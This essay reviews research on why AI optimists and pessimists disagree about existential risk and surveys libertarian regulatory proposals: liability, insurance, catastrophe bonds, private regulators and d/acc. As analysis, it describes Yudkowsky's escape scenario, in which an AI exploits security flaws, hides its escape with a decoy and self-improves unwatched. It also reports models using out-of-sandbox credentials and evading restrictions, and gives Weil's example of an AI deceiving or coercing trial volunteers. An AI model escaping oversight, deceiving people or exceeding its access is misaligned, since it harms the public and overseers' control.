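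The method found many disagreements about values when guests discussed AI and human relationships, which suggests it can detect them. Values made up 29.6 percent of the roots of disagreement in that debate. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, said that 80 percent of its conversations make users feel better immediately. In a separate interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute such measurements but thought human company was preferable.

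However, the method would probably miss some optimists who would accept machine successors, which matters for the successor explanation. In the 2025 version, the models supplied more than 90 percent of the moral premises themselves. They gave the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superhuman AI, the unstated premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. He surely holds that premise, but a model asked to complete an optimist's argument will probably supply it too, even if the optimist would be content with machine successors and left that unsaid out of politeness.

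The boundaries between the labels are also blurry. The 2025 version, for example, compares Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says engineers can control an AI's behavior through its design. The models classified this as a disagreement about fact. But nobody has built a superhuman AI, so the two men disagree about what would happen if somebody did. In the 2026 version, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict about 74 percent of the time, and agreed on its type in 85 percent of those cases. That is decent agreement, although models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

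This kind of method can only examine the reasons people give. Somebody who rejects AI regulation because it would hurt a friend's startup is unlikely to say so on a podcast. Truong and colleagues assume that guests are trying to be coherent, but not that they are sincere. The guests also don't represent either camp very well, because Fridman chose them, asked them different questions, and gave more time to ideas than most interviewers would.

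### Five questions behind the split

The researchers also grouped the causal arguments about existential risk under five questions. The table gives the argument that the most guests used on each side.

| Question | Most common optimistic argument | Most common pessimistic argument |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly could AI gain decisive power? | There is no credible path to superhuman AI soon (10 guests) | Technology is growing faster than people's wisdom in using it (10) |
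| Can engineers control what AI wants? | AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to dominate (5) | A misaligned superhuman AI would push humanity aside (12) |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI itself? | AI is a tool, so the harm comes from people (8) | Whoever controls the strongest AI could oppress everyone else (7) |
| Would AI protect humanity or replace it? | AI could help prevent wars, pandemics and other disasters (5) | AI would make people obsolete and become their successor (6) |
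| Is it too early for precautions? | Other dangers are more certain and should come first (5) | Complacency is already delaying safety work (6) |

Optimists and pessimists do not really disagree about misuse. A person can worry about both dictators misusing AI and AI disobeying people, and Verdon worries a great deal about the first.

In the 2025 version, Truong and colleagues found one theme in nearly all of these causal disagreements. Optimists treat AI as something people design, while pessimists treat it as something that emerges from a process nobody fully understands and so may surprise its makers.

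This is odd if worldview explains the disagreement. People who favor free markets usually emphasize how badly planners understand complicated systems, and Verdon and bayeslord make this a central argument against control. One might expect people with this view to be especially quick to believe that a trained AI will do things its developers didn't intend. Yet on this question, Yudkowsky sounds more like a critic of central planning than LeCun does. A market enthusiast could answer that companies don't need foresight because they fix their products after the first failures. The disagreement is then about whether people would survive a first failure, which is again a question about causes.

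### Andreessen and Yudkowsky compared

Andreessen and Yudkowsky are the pair most relevant to the split among technophiles. Both appeared in the pilot for the 2025 study, but their comparison is in the supplement to the 2026 version. They gave separate interviews, so neither was answering the other.

As in his June essay, Andreessen complains that the fear of catastrophe is untestable. He adds that the arguments for it contradict themselves and that the destruction of humanity is an extraordinary thing to claim. He concludes that the fear is unfounded speculation.

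In Yudkowsky's scenario, companies train AI on computers connected to the internet, and an AI that understood its situation and was good at finding security flaws could escape through that connection. It would rather exploit a flaw than ask a person for help, because asking is slow and might raise the alarm. It would hide its escape, perhaps by leaving a decoy, and then improve itself on computers that nobody was watching closely until it could kill everyone.

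The models found four conflicts between the two arguments, of which two were roots:

- Andreessen says the arguments for catastrophe have no testable content, and Yudkowsky offers a specific scenario. The models labeled this a disagreement about fact. It leads to a further disagreement about what counts as unfalsifiable speculation.
- Andreessen says the arguments contradict themselves, and Yudkowsky gives a series of causes and effects that seems to hang together. The models labeled this causal. It leads to a disagreement about whether such an AI could in fact destroy humanity.

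Truong and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree partly about what kind of claim should count as evidence. This seems right, and it makes their dispute harder to settle than an ordinary disagreement about the future. Some of the early steps in Yudkowsky's story can be tested, but nobody can safely test its end. By 2026 developers had seen models use credentials from outside a sandbox and break into other companies' systems, which is roughly how the story begins. Someone who accepts long arguments will treat these early steps as confirmation, while someone who distrusts them can say that stealing a password is still far from killing everyone.

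The labels are also uncertain. In another comparison of the same two men, the researchers classified a conflict over whether the arguments for catastrophe are testable and coherent as a conflict of values. They did the same with a conflict between Verdon and Bostrom over whether estimates of the risk justify any action. "Values" in this study evidently includes opinions about good reasoning as well as good outcomes. Only eleven of more than 19,000 conflicts needed relabeling this way, so the totals hardly change.

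### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, made forecasts and argued with each other online and in video calls. The study appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

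The skeptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and two experts on AI or related risks. The members of the worried group were all such experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other people in effective altruism. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
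| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, afterward | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

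At the end of the project, the worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the skeptics'. Many participants said that even the small changes in their forecasts weren't due to the arguments they had heard. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, so lack of effort is not a good explanation for the disagreement. The institute also reported that the groups could summarize each other's arguments well.

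The skeptics may have missed an important part of the worried group's position. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the worried group's own account began with the point that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics left this out when they described the position. Hanson makes the same kind of argument about the opposite outcome, saying that a takeover requires many unlikely things to happen together.

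The skeptics were not dismissing AI. They were just as confident as the worried group that it would surpass people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100, and many found their own low estimates of catastrophe worryingly high. They expected the worst outcomes to take much longer, with AI becoming the main force in the world some 400 years later than the worried group predicted. (The "very bad outcomes" in the last row include a major fall in population and very low well-being, as well as extinction.)

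The institute names four disagreements that do much to explain the difference: how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Differences on several such questions can compound into a much larger one. Suppose that catastrophe by 2100 requires four things to go wrong. Someone who gives each a 67 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, will put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, while someone who gives each a 19 percent chance will put it at 0.13 percent. These results nearly match the two groups' actual forecasts, though neither person is especially confident about any single step.

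But people would be unlikely to lean the same way on four separate questions unless something connected their answers. Part of the connection is artificial, because the institute picked participants for their extreme disagreement. Somebody who was pessimistic about AI's goals and optimistic about society's response would have made a moderate forecast, and probably wouldn't have been picked. The rest may come from a more general outlook.

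### What would change their minds

The institute asked the participants for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would alarm the skeptics, while several more years without one would reassure the worried group. Yet learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

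This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a sensible person shouldn't expect new evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction. If they did, they should have changed the forecast already. Suppose a worried person puts catastrophe at 25 percent, and would move to 30 percent if METR found the dangerous abilities and to 20 percent if it didn't. If they think both results are equally likely, their average expected forecast is still 25 percent. An outsider who sees only a 30 percent chance of the alarming result will expect them to end up at 23 percent, on average. The outsider therefore expects the gap between them to narrow by only 2 points, even though either result would move the worried person by 5.

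The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Popular subjects such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years mattered little to either group, which suggests that much of the public debate about AI is irrelevant to people with settled opinions on extinction.

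The institute also found broader underlying differences in how the groups think. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the history of large mammals, many of which died out soon after humans reached their continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future and preferred to wait for a demonstration.

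Andreessen makes a similar demand when he asks for a testable hypothesis, Cowen when he asks for a model, and Hanson when he wants to see the problem in substantial form. The superforecasters are evidence that someone can reach this position without any special dislike of regulation, since the institute chose most of them for their success at forecasting, not for their politics. Their doubts suggest that a high standard of proof is a common reason for skepticism about AI catastrophe, among libertarians and many other people. Libertarians may have an additional reason to like that standard, since it leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict something.

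Another reader of the institute's summary suggested that pessimists may rely on theory because their position requires it, not because their outlook differs. AI has never caused an extinction, so a skeptic can simply cite history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen. This is plausible, and one could test it by asking the same people about a subject where the AI skeptics are the ones who expect a break with history.

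The skeptics' record on AI is not reassuring, though. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's earlier and larger forecasting tournament found that both superforecasters and experts badly underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that AI has since achieved. People who assume that the world changes slowly will make this mistake when it changes fast. This doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction, since surprising progress on tests is much more common than the extinction of a species.

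### Two manifestos and two ideas of authority

The camps' manifestos give a very different impression from their forecasts. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with *The Problem*, a statement by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI does now to disadvantaged groups. The comparison covers their views of the future, the social order, the role of technology and how much people can still influence events.

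The texts disagree about who has the right to make decisions about AI. Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs and markets, and describes regulators as obstacles. MIRI wants governments to coordinate worldwide and build an "off switch" for the development of superhuman AI. DAIR wants the communities that AI affects to take part in research and to be able to refuse a technology altogether. Oldenburg and Papyshev see these as conflicting visions of society as well as policy.

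The three texts also fit three of Douglas's four worldviews surprisingly well, with Andreessen as the individualist, MIRI as the hierarchist and DAIR as the egalitarian. A believer in the worldview explanation would hope to find this pattern.

But MIRI's remedy may follow from its forecast. Someone who expects any superhuman AI to kill everyone, wherever it is built, will want a worldwide ban even if they would abolish half the government's other powers. Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, called for a treaty only after he changed his mind about the danger. One would have to ask MIRI's authors about housing, medicine or taxes to find out whether they are hierarchists. Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose only one text for each camp, and authors are most likely to exaggerate in a manifesto.

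They argue that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. This describes the tone fairly, but it is a weak criticism. A passenger who says the car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes may be wrong but is not a fatalist, because the driver still has a choice.

### Why causal disagreements do not rule out a worldview

Truong and colleagues say that cultural accounts of risk would not have predicted their results. A cultural theorist can fairly reply that worldviews shape people's opinions by making some *factual* beliefs seem more plausible than others. Kahan's subjects disagreed about how dangerous climate change is, not about whether a ruined climate would be bad. If somebody ran a thousand arguments about climate change through the same language models, most of the root disagreements would probably concern causes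 and forecasts, even though worldviews predict people's opinions on climate change quite well.

The podcast study can therefore show what people argue about, but not why they find one causal claim more convincing than another. However, if the reply can accommodate any pattern of reasons, then no analysis of reasons can support the worldview explanation either, and its defenders need another kind of evidence.

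Some evidence suggests that a general disposition contributes to the split, though perhaps not the one cultural theory describes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that people's forecasts of different catastrophes are correlated, even when the catastrophes seem unrelated. It suggests that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general are especially likely to study them and become experts. Likewise, unusually optimistic people could be more likely to become founders and investors. Temperament rather than individualism could then explain some of the split.

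### How well each explanation does

The forecast explanation is the best-supported description of the disagreement. Two very different studies found that the camps disagree mainly about how AI will develop and what it will cause. Events may also affect opinions. After ChatGPT appeared, the odds that a guest on Fridman's podcast would draw a pessimistic conclusion about AI were about 1.5 times as high, although Fridman may also have begun inviting gloomier guests. But the explanation is incomplete, because if the groups differed only in what they knew, eight weeks of serious discussion should have brought them closer together than it did.

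Optimists and pessimists may differ in political worldview, but this is unproven. The manifestos are consistent with such a difference, but also with the simpler explanation that people who fear extinction want strong measures. There is better evidence that the two groups differ in how much they trust theoretical arguments. That is a difference in worldview in the ordinary sense, but it has no obvious place on Douglas's diagram.

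The successor explanation fits a minority of optimists. By a generous count, about 12 of the 101 optimistic arguments in the podcast study's catalog treat a future of machines or human-machine hybrids as acceptable, or at least as better than the end of all life. In one, a guest suggests that an AI that wiped out humanity would probably have some higher purpose. Most optimists argue that AI won't wipe anyone out, and they would have little reason to emphasize this if they didn't mind that outcome. Even if the language models missed some people who were hiding their real views, the explanation can't account for Andreessen, who insists that the machines will work for us.

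Incentives probably have some influence. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, industry leaders' odds of reaching an optimistic rather than a pessimistic conclusion were about 2.2 times those of academics. This could be because money affects judgment, or because optimists are more likely to start companies.

Group loyalty has more direct support. The forecasting participants said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. This may be reasonable, since a well-informed friend who changes their mind has probably seen some evidence. But it also means that groups who trust different people can keep disagreeing for a long time. Status is harder to assess, because explanations based on it are easy to come up with and the two offered here include no measurements. One podcast guest attributed the fear of AI to male scientists'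 anxiety about no longer being the smartest people around. A reader of the institute's summary made an almost opposite point, that AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

### Evidence that would separate them

Researchers could test the worldview explanation by repeating Kahan's geoengineering experiment with engineers and investors, using an article about losing control of AI. Before the article, each participant would read one of three news stories, about a proposed licensing agency, a proposal to spend more on alignment research, or an unrelated topic. After reading both, participants would forecast specific steps, such as whether an AI will evade shutdown by 2030. If individualists' forecasts do not depend on which story they read, the worldview explanation loses support.

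A fourth story, in which the leading AI companies consider a voluntary agreement to slow down, could help separate the influence of worldview from that of money. Such an agreement would cost an investor a great deal but give no government new power. An investor who dismissed the danger only after reading about a licensing agency would seem to be reacting to government authority, while one who dismissed it after either story might be thinking of their portfolio. It would also help to follow the same people before and after they change jobs or sell their shares.

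Researchers can test the successor explanation by asking people separately how likely it is that humans will be gone by 2200 and how bad that would be if capable, contented machines took their place. Surveys that ask only about "catastrophe" combine the two questions, because respondents must decide for themselves whether a future without people counts as catastrophic.

In 2030, most of the institute's questions will have answers, which will partly test whether the camps differ mainly in their forecasts. If they do, the answers should bring the camps somewhat closer together. But even one of the best questions was expected to close only a twentieth of the gap, so two groups of open-minded people could still be far apart afterward.

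## Arguments over regulation among people who like technology and markets

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before 2030, while skeptics and safety-minded technophiles still make very different forecasts. Most safety-minded technophiles accept the usual case for free markets, so the two camps argue largely about whether AI is an exception to it.

### What regulators cannot know

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the best-known argument against central planning. Millions of people each hold a small part of the knowledge an economy depends on, and much of it soon goes out of date. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without hearing about the mine. A planner would have to know about both the mine and every manufacturer's alternatives.

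An AI regulator would similarly have to know which systems are dangerous and which precautions work, and keep up as both change. Early attempts suggest this is hard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many legal definitions of a powerful model would have missed the first reasoning models, though these were plainly among the best. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a similar example in *d/acc* (2025). A California bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a nearly state-of-the-art model for about $6 million. E/acc's founders would add that planners suppress useful variety.

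But prices leave out costs that neither the buyer nor the seller has to pay. If a tin smelter poisons a river, the price of tin doesn't include the damage unless the law makes the smelter pay for it. The price of an AI subscription likewise leaves out any danger to people who aren't customers. Hayek was also writing about knowledge that people already have, and nobody yet knows how to reliably control an AI much more capable than humans. His followers can correctly answer that competition also produces new knowledge, but companies compete to learn what customers will pay for, which may not include the safety of strangers.

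Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, uses the knowledge problem to argue for liability. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he says that a regulator who writes detailed rules must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it. A court that makes companies pay for harm needs to know only how large the risk is, and can leave the companies to work out what to do. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against detailed safety rules than against liability.

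### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to explain why some American states banned Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors. Andreessen borrowed the word "bootleggers" from this story for his June 2023 essay, and he thinks the bootleggers usually win. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that his Baptists are the people who spread the moral panic about AI.

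Suppose that complying with a licensing law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend only 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, and it might welcome the law because a startup with $20 million in revenue would have to close.

Ball thinks regulatory capture seldom requires corruption, because regulators who depend on companies for technical information find it hard not to defer to them. He worries more about capture by other industries, since technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades. Doctors, lawyers and teachers could press a central AI regulator to protect their jobs, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check everything an AI produces.

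OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules on June 2, 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, one of the blueprint's three main proposals was to turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Andreessen would expect a bootlegger to publish such a blueprint, but OpenAI's support alone doesn't show whether it wants to keep out competitors, avoid obeying many different laws, or enact laws it thinks are good.

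The better test is who would bear a rule's costs. Exempting small developers from a licensing law removes much of the advantage it would give large companies. Companies also lobby *against* rules, so a government that does nothing may have been captured too. Knowing who profits from a rule also doesn't show whether it works. Sprinkler makers, for example, profit from fire codes that save lives.

### Whether controls concentrate power

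Buterin shares Verdon's fear of central control, although he takes AI catastrophe much more seriously. He argues that danger often comes from central authorities. His examples are that government-funded research may have started the COVID pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He considers militaries the most likely to cause a disaster with superhuman AI, but he expects AI safety laws to exempt them by default. A strict law could then leave the most dangerous systems in military hands.

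Power can also become concentrated without regulation. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI, and a government that doesn't regulate them may leave them in charge. Some people in e/acc think spreading AI widely will prevent tyranny. Buterin replies that if attacking is easier than defending, everyone will live in constant danger until somebody offers protection and then stays in power permanently.

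Some regulations concentrate more power than others. An agency that can forbid any large training run has enormous power over the industry, while a law that lets injured people sue gives some power to thousands of judges and juries. The fear of concentrated power is therefore a good argument against some regulations, but not all.

### Trial and error when a failure is final

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) argues that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting what goes wrong. In his view, demanding proof of safety in advance prevents people from learning and deprives them of the safety a new technology would have brought. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm, to anticipation, because money spent on a predicted danger is not available for the one that actually occurs. He allowed that anticipation works well when people can predict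 a danger and know what to do about it.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long opposed technology regulation, defends a similar idea, which he calls "permissionless innovation". He argues that new technology should be legal by default and that society should deal with harms after they appear. Aviation is a good example of what this can achieve. Early aircraft crashed often, investigators learned from the wreckage, and flying became very safe.

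This argument, like e/acc's case for variety, works only if people survive the failures. If each trial has an independent probability p of ruin, the probability of surviving n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of ruin per trial | Chance of surviving 100 trials | Chance of surviving 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A 1 percent risk of catastrophe looks acceptable once, but taking it a hundred times will probably end in catastrophe. The benefits of the other 99 trials can't make up for that the way profits on 99 investments can make up for one bankruptcy.

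These figures assume that people learn nothing from one trial to the next. If they learned enough from each trial to make the next one 5 percent less risky, starting from a 1 percent risk, they would have about an 82 percent chance of surviving all 100. But they would have to learn from trials that did not end in ruin. The trials might also share a single danger instead of each carrying a separate risk. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI is deadly for some general reason, and otherwise no risk, humanity's chance of surviving 100 trials is at least 99 percent.

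Skeptics reply that AI will fail in small and visible ways first. In his 2023 post *Foom Liability*, Hanson argues that a takeover requires so many things to go wrong that for every complete disaster there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. The incidents of 2025 and 2026, in which models got around restrictions and their developers noticed, fit this prediction, and Wildavsky might well have considered them examples of the system working.

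Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil on AXRP, worried that a very capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that some systems will attempt a takeover before they are strong enough to succeed, and others will care about a narrow task and not mind being caught. His example was an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, can't find enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Patients get sick and sue, which reveals the problem. But Weil conceded that some dangers may produce no near misses.

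A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. A company that would bear little of the harm from a future catastrophe may fix only the failure that embarrassed it and not the underlying cause.

### An exception for people who never agreed

Libertarians generally think people should be free to risk their own lives and money, but not other people's. Someone who buys an AI subscription has at least agreed to something, but an AI catastrophe would also kill farmers who have never used a computer.

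Consent alone can't be the test, because drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and a rule against all such risks would forbid driving. The usual solution is to make drivers pay for the injuries they cause, and the prospect of paying makes them careful. This fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. It also fails for smaller disasters if the AI company responsible can't pay. Weil says that liability insurance currently covers at most around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use, that covers about 1,000 deaths.

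Weil imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion from an AI that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, or $80 billion at $10 million per life. The company would go ahead because its owners would bear only a tiny part of that loss. The project would still be worthwhile on these figures if customers' expected benefit were over $30 billion. The example therefore supports making the company account for the expected deaths, but not necessarily stopping the project.

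Companies may also misjudge the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several reasons, including overconfident founders, a race for market share, and the hope of a government bailout. Ball, who cites Mill, Hayek and Nozick, thinks even a classically liberal society may limit the catastrophic misuse of new abilities, because it is least prepared for them when they first appear.

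Skeptics can fairly object that anybody could use this exception against any technology by describing a disaster. In response, Hanson suggests looking for policies that would help a great deal if the danger is real and do little harm if it isn't. Several proposals try to meet this standard.

| Proposal | Who decides | When | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's takeoff liability | Courts, using a fixed formula | After harm that resembles the start of a takeoff | Near misses greatly outnumber disasters |
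| Weil's punitive damages | Juries, after hearing rival experts | After harm that could have been far worse | Juries can roughly estimate how much worse |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, above a legal minimum | Before a company releases an AI | Insurers can price the risk and will insist on safety |
| Ball's private governance | Private regulators that a government commission licenses | At certification and in yearly audits | Companies fear lawsuits enough to join |
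| Buterin's d/acc | Inventors and the people who fund them | Before attackers have much stronger AI | Defense can keep up with attack |

### Liability for near misses

Hanson would hold AI companies strictly liable for some harms, meaning that they would have to pay however careful they had been. The law already treats dynamite and pet tigers this way, because courts find it hard to judge how much care is enough. He would set the damages D by a formula:

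D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount that makes even a small harm expensive, and F is a multiplier above 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deliberately deceived people.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
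- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole from others.

If M and H are each $1 million and F is 3, an accident with no warning signs costs $2 million, one with four warning signs costs $162 million, and one with all eight costs about $13 billion. Hanson would also require insurance, and he later added that most of the extra money should go to a broad group of people rather than to the victims. Yudkowsky, who usually disagrees with Hanson, said the scheme could help if it applied worldwide.

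But the formula suits current AI less well, because agents that can do many tasks are now ordinary commercial products. With F at 3, a fairly mundane accident could cost nine times as much. Weil also objects that the eight signs deserve different weights and that some are matters of degree. An AI might be only "sorta kinda self-improving", and a judge would have to decide whether that counts.

Weil would have juries estimate the danger directly. After an AI caused a harm people could sue over, experts for each side would testify about how much worse it could have been, given what the company should have known when it released the system. The jury would then add punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. These damages would be largest where preventing the actual harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

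In Weil's one-in-a-million example, the expected loss is $80 billion. Suppose the AI also has a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss first. For the company to expect to pay $80 billion, a jury would have to award $800 billion after the near miss, which is 80 times what insurers now cover. If the chance of extinction were one in 100 million, the award would be $8 billion and the scheme could work. Once an award is large enough to bankrupt a company, a greater risk doesn't increase the penalty. The fear of bankruptcy would still make most companies more careful, but Weil's method gives the most accurate incentives for risks much smaller than those Yudkowsky worries about.

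The law is another obstacle. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed compensation. Weil doubts that courts will change this on their own, although legislatures could change much of it. In a post for LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, he adds that liability can't easily deal with races between companies, because a company whose new model leads rivals to be careless does not have to pay for the harm those rivals cause.

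He once campaigned for a carbon tax but considers a tax less suitable for AI, because two AI systems of the same size may differ enormously in how dangerous they are, while every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage.

Strict liability appeals to people with very different forecasts, including Hanson, who thinks a sudden takeover is very unlikely, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. The institute asked for strict liability for catastrophic harm in July 2026, in Tsalidis's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. People who agree on the principle can still disagree about a great deal, including the size of the damages.

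### Insurers as regulators

Liability does little to deter a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary. Weil mentions Yann LeCun as someone who might not worry about a penalty for a disaster he doesn't expect. If the law requires insurance, the developer also has to persuade an insurer that the risk is low, and the insurer loses money if it underestimates that risk.

Insurers can charge careless companies more, inspect them, and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. But insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else will pay. Trout finds that insurers have sometimes reduced harm overall and sometimes not. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes, preferably through one specialized insurer that the major developers own together. A single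 insurer would have no competitors to undercut. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.)

A single insurer would also be a monopoly with power over who may build advanced AI, which should trouble anyone who fears central control. Withholding insurance can be a very effective way to stop an industry. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to have liability insurance. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to that insurance, they could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted.

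The legal minimum is therefore critical. A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, first interprets his proposal as a near-total ban on human-level AI, but then supports requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Officials would have to choose the figure, which brings back Hayek's problem of what they can know. In a February talk listed by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. To apply these requirements, officials would need good tests of those capabilities.

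The market is still small compared with the danger. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil guess that investors would want 10 to 14 percent a year. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, enough for at most 50 deaths at $10 million per life.

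The bonds might be more useful for the prices they produce. Developers rated riskier by an independent safety index would pay more, and a lack of buyers would suggest that investors saw more danger than developers did. But investors would still face the problem that affects interest rates. One reader of the proposal pointed out that after the worst catastrophes there would be no courts to confirm a claim.

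Strict liability could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it would duplicate cover people already have and raise the total cost of insurance, possibly by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is strongest for common, minor accidents, where people often have their own insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2025) favors a mixed approach, with lighter liability for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars, and stricter liability for AI agents.

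### Competing private regulators

Ball, who was a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center when he wrote his paper, thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern the most advanced AI. He argues that nobody can sue a telephone company because a criminal used a telephone, and that AI will have even more uses. In his view, a few juries with no expertise could set the rules for the whole industry. He also considers lawsuits wasteful, since only about half of the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries.

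His alternative has four steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private regulators that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. AI developers may choose one of these regulators, meet its safety standards and accept an audit every year.
3. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort, the branch of law that covers most civil injuries, over harm from users' misuse of its AI. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent loses this protection.
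4. If a regulator neglects its job, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer it certified loses protection.

Competition should keep the regulators efficient and let them try different methods. The last step is supposed to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator, because a disaster caused by one of its clients could expose the others to lawsuits. This is clever, but the commission might hesitate to take that step against a regulator that had certified most of the industry.

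The legal protection developers get for joining Ball's plan covers misuse by customers, so the plan addresses AI catastrophe less than it first appears to. If a model escaped from its developer's own computers and began defrauding people, the developer would still face an ordinary lawsuit. The plan might well make such an escape less likely, since its standards could cover security and alignment.

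An article in The Dispatch argues that Dean Ball's plan for private AI governance depends on liability remaining unpleasant, because otherwise developers have no reason to join. Fixing the faults Ball finds in tort law would therefore weaken his plan. The article also warns that governments could lose touch with the technology if they left governance to others. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, likes the market-driven approach but thinks it has limits once AI becomes transformative or a matter of national security. A government developing AI in secret, for instance, would not need protection from lawsuits.

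*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) argues for voluntary standards that companies and other interested groups develop together in an open process. It calls this a "second-best" approach for when the ideal one is impractical. Voluntary standards have worked well for earlier digital technologies, but those standards mostly helped products work together, so every company had a reason to follow them. With AI safety standards, a developer may gain an advantage by skipping an expensive test.

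### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's "d/acc" stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to develop technology quickly, but to favor inventions that protect more than they threaten and that don't put anyone in charge. He proposes defenses against several ways an AI might take over. It could hack computers, so he wants more secure software. It could create a plague, so he wants better air filters, wastewater testing for new viruses, and published vaccine designs that any modern medical facility can use. It could manipulate people, so he wants better ways to check claims.

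People who disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe can still want these inventions. Cleaner air also prevents flu, and secure software also stops thieves. The inventions meet Hanson's test of costing little if the danger is imaginary. Markets will probably underfund them, because someone who publishes a free vaccine design can't charge everyone it protects. Buterin has worked on ways to pay for such public goods without a central authority choosing which ones to fund.

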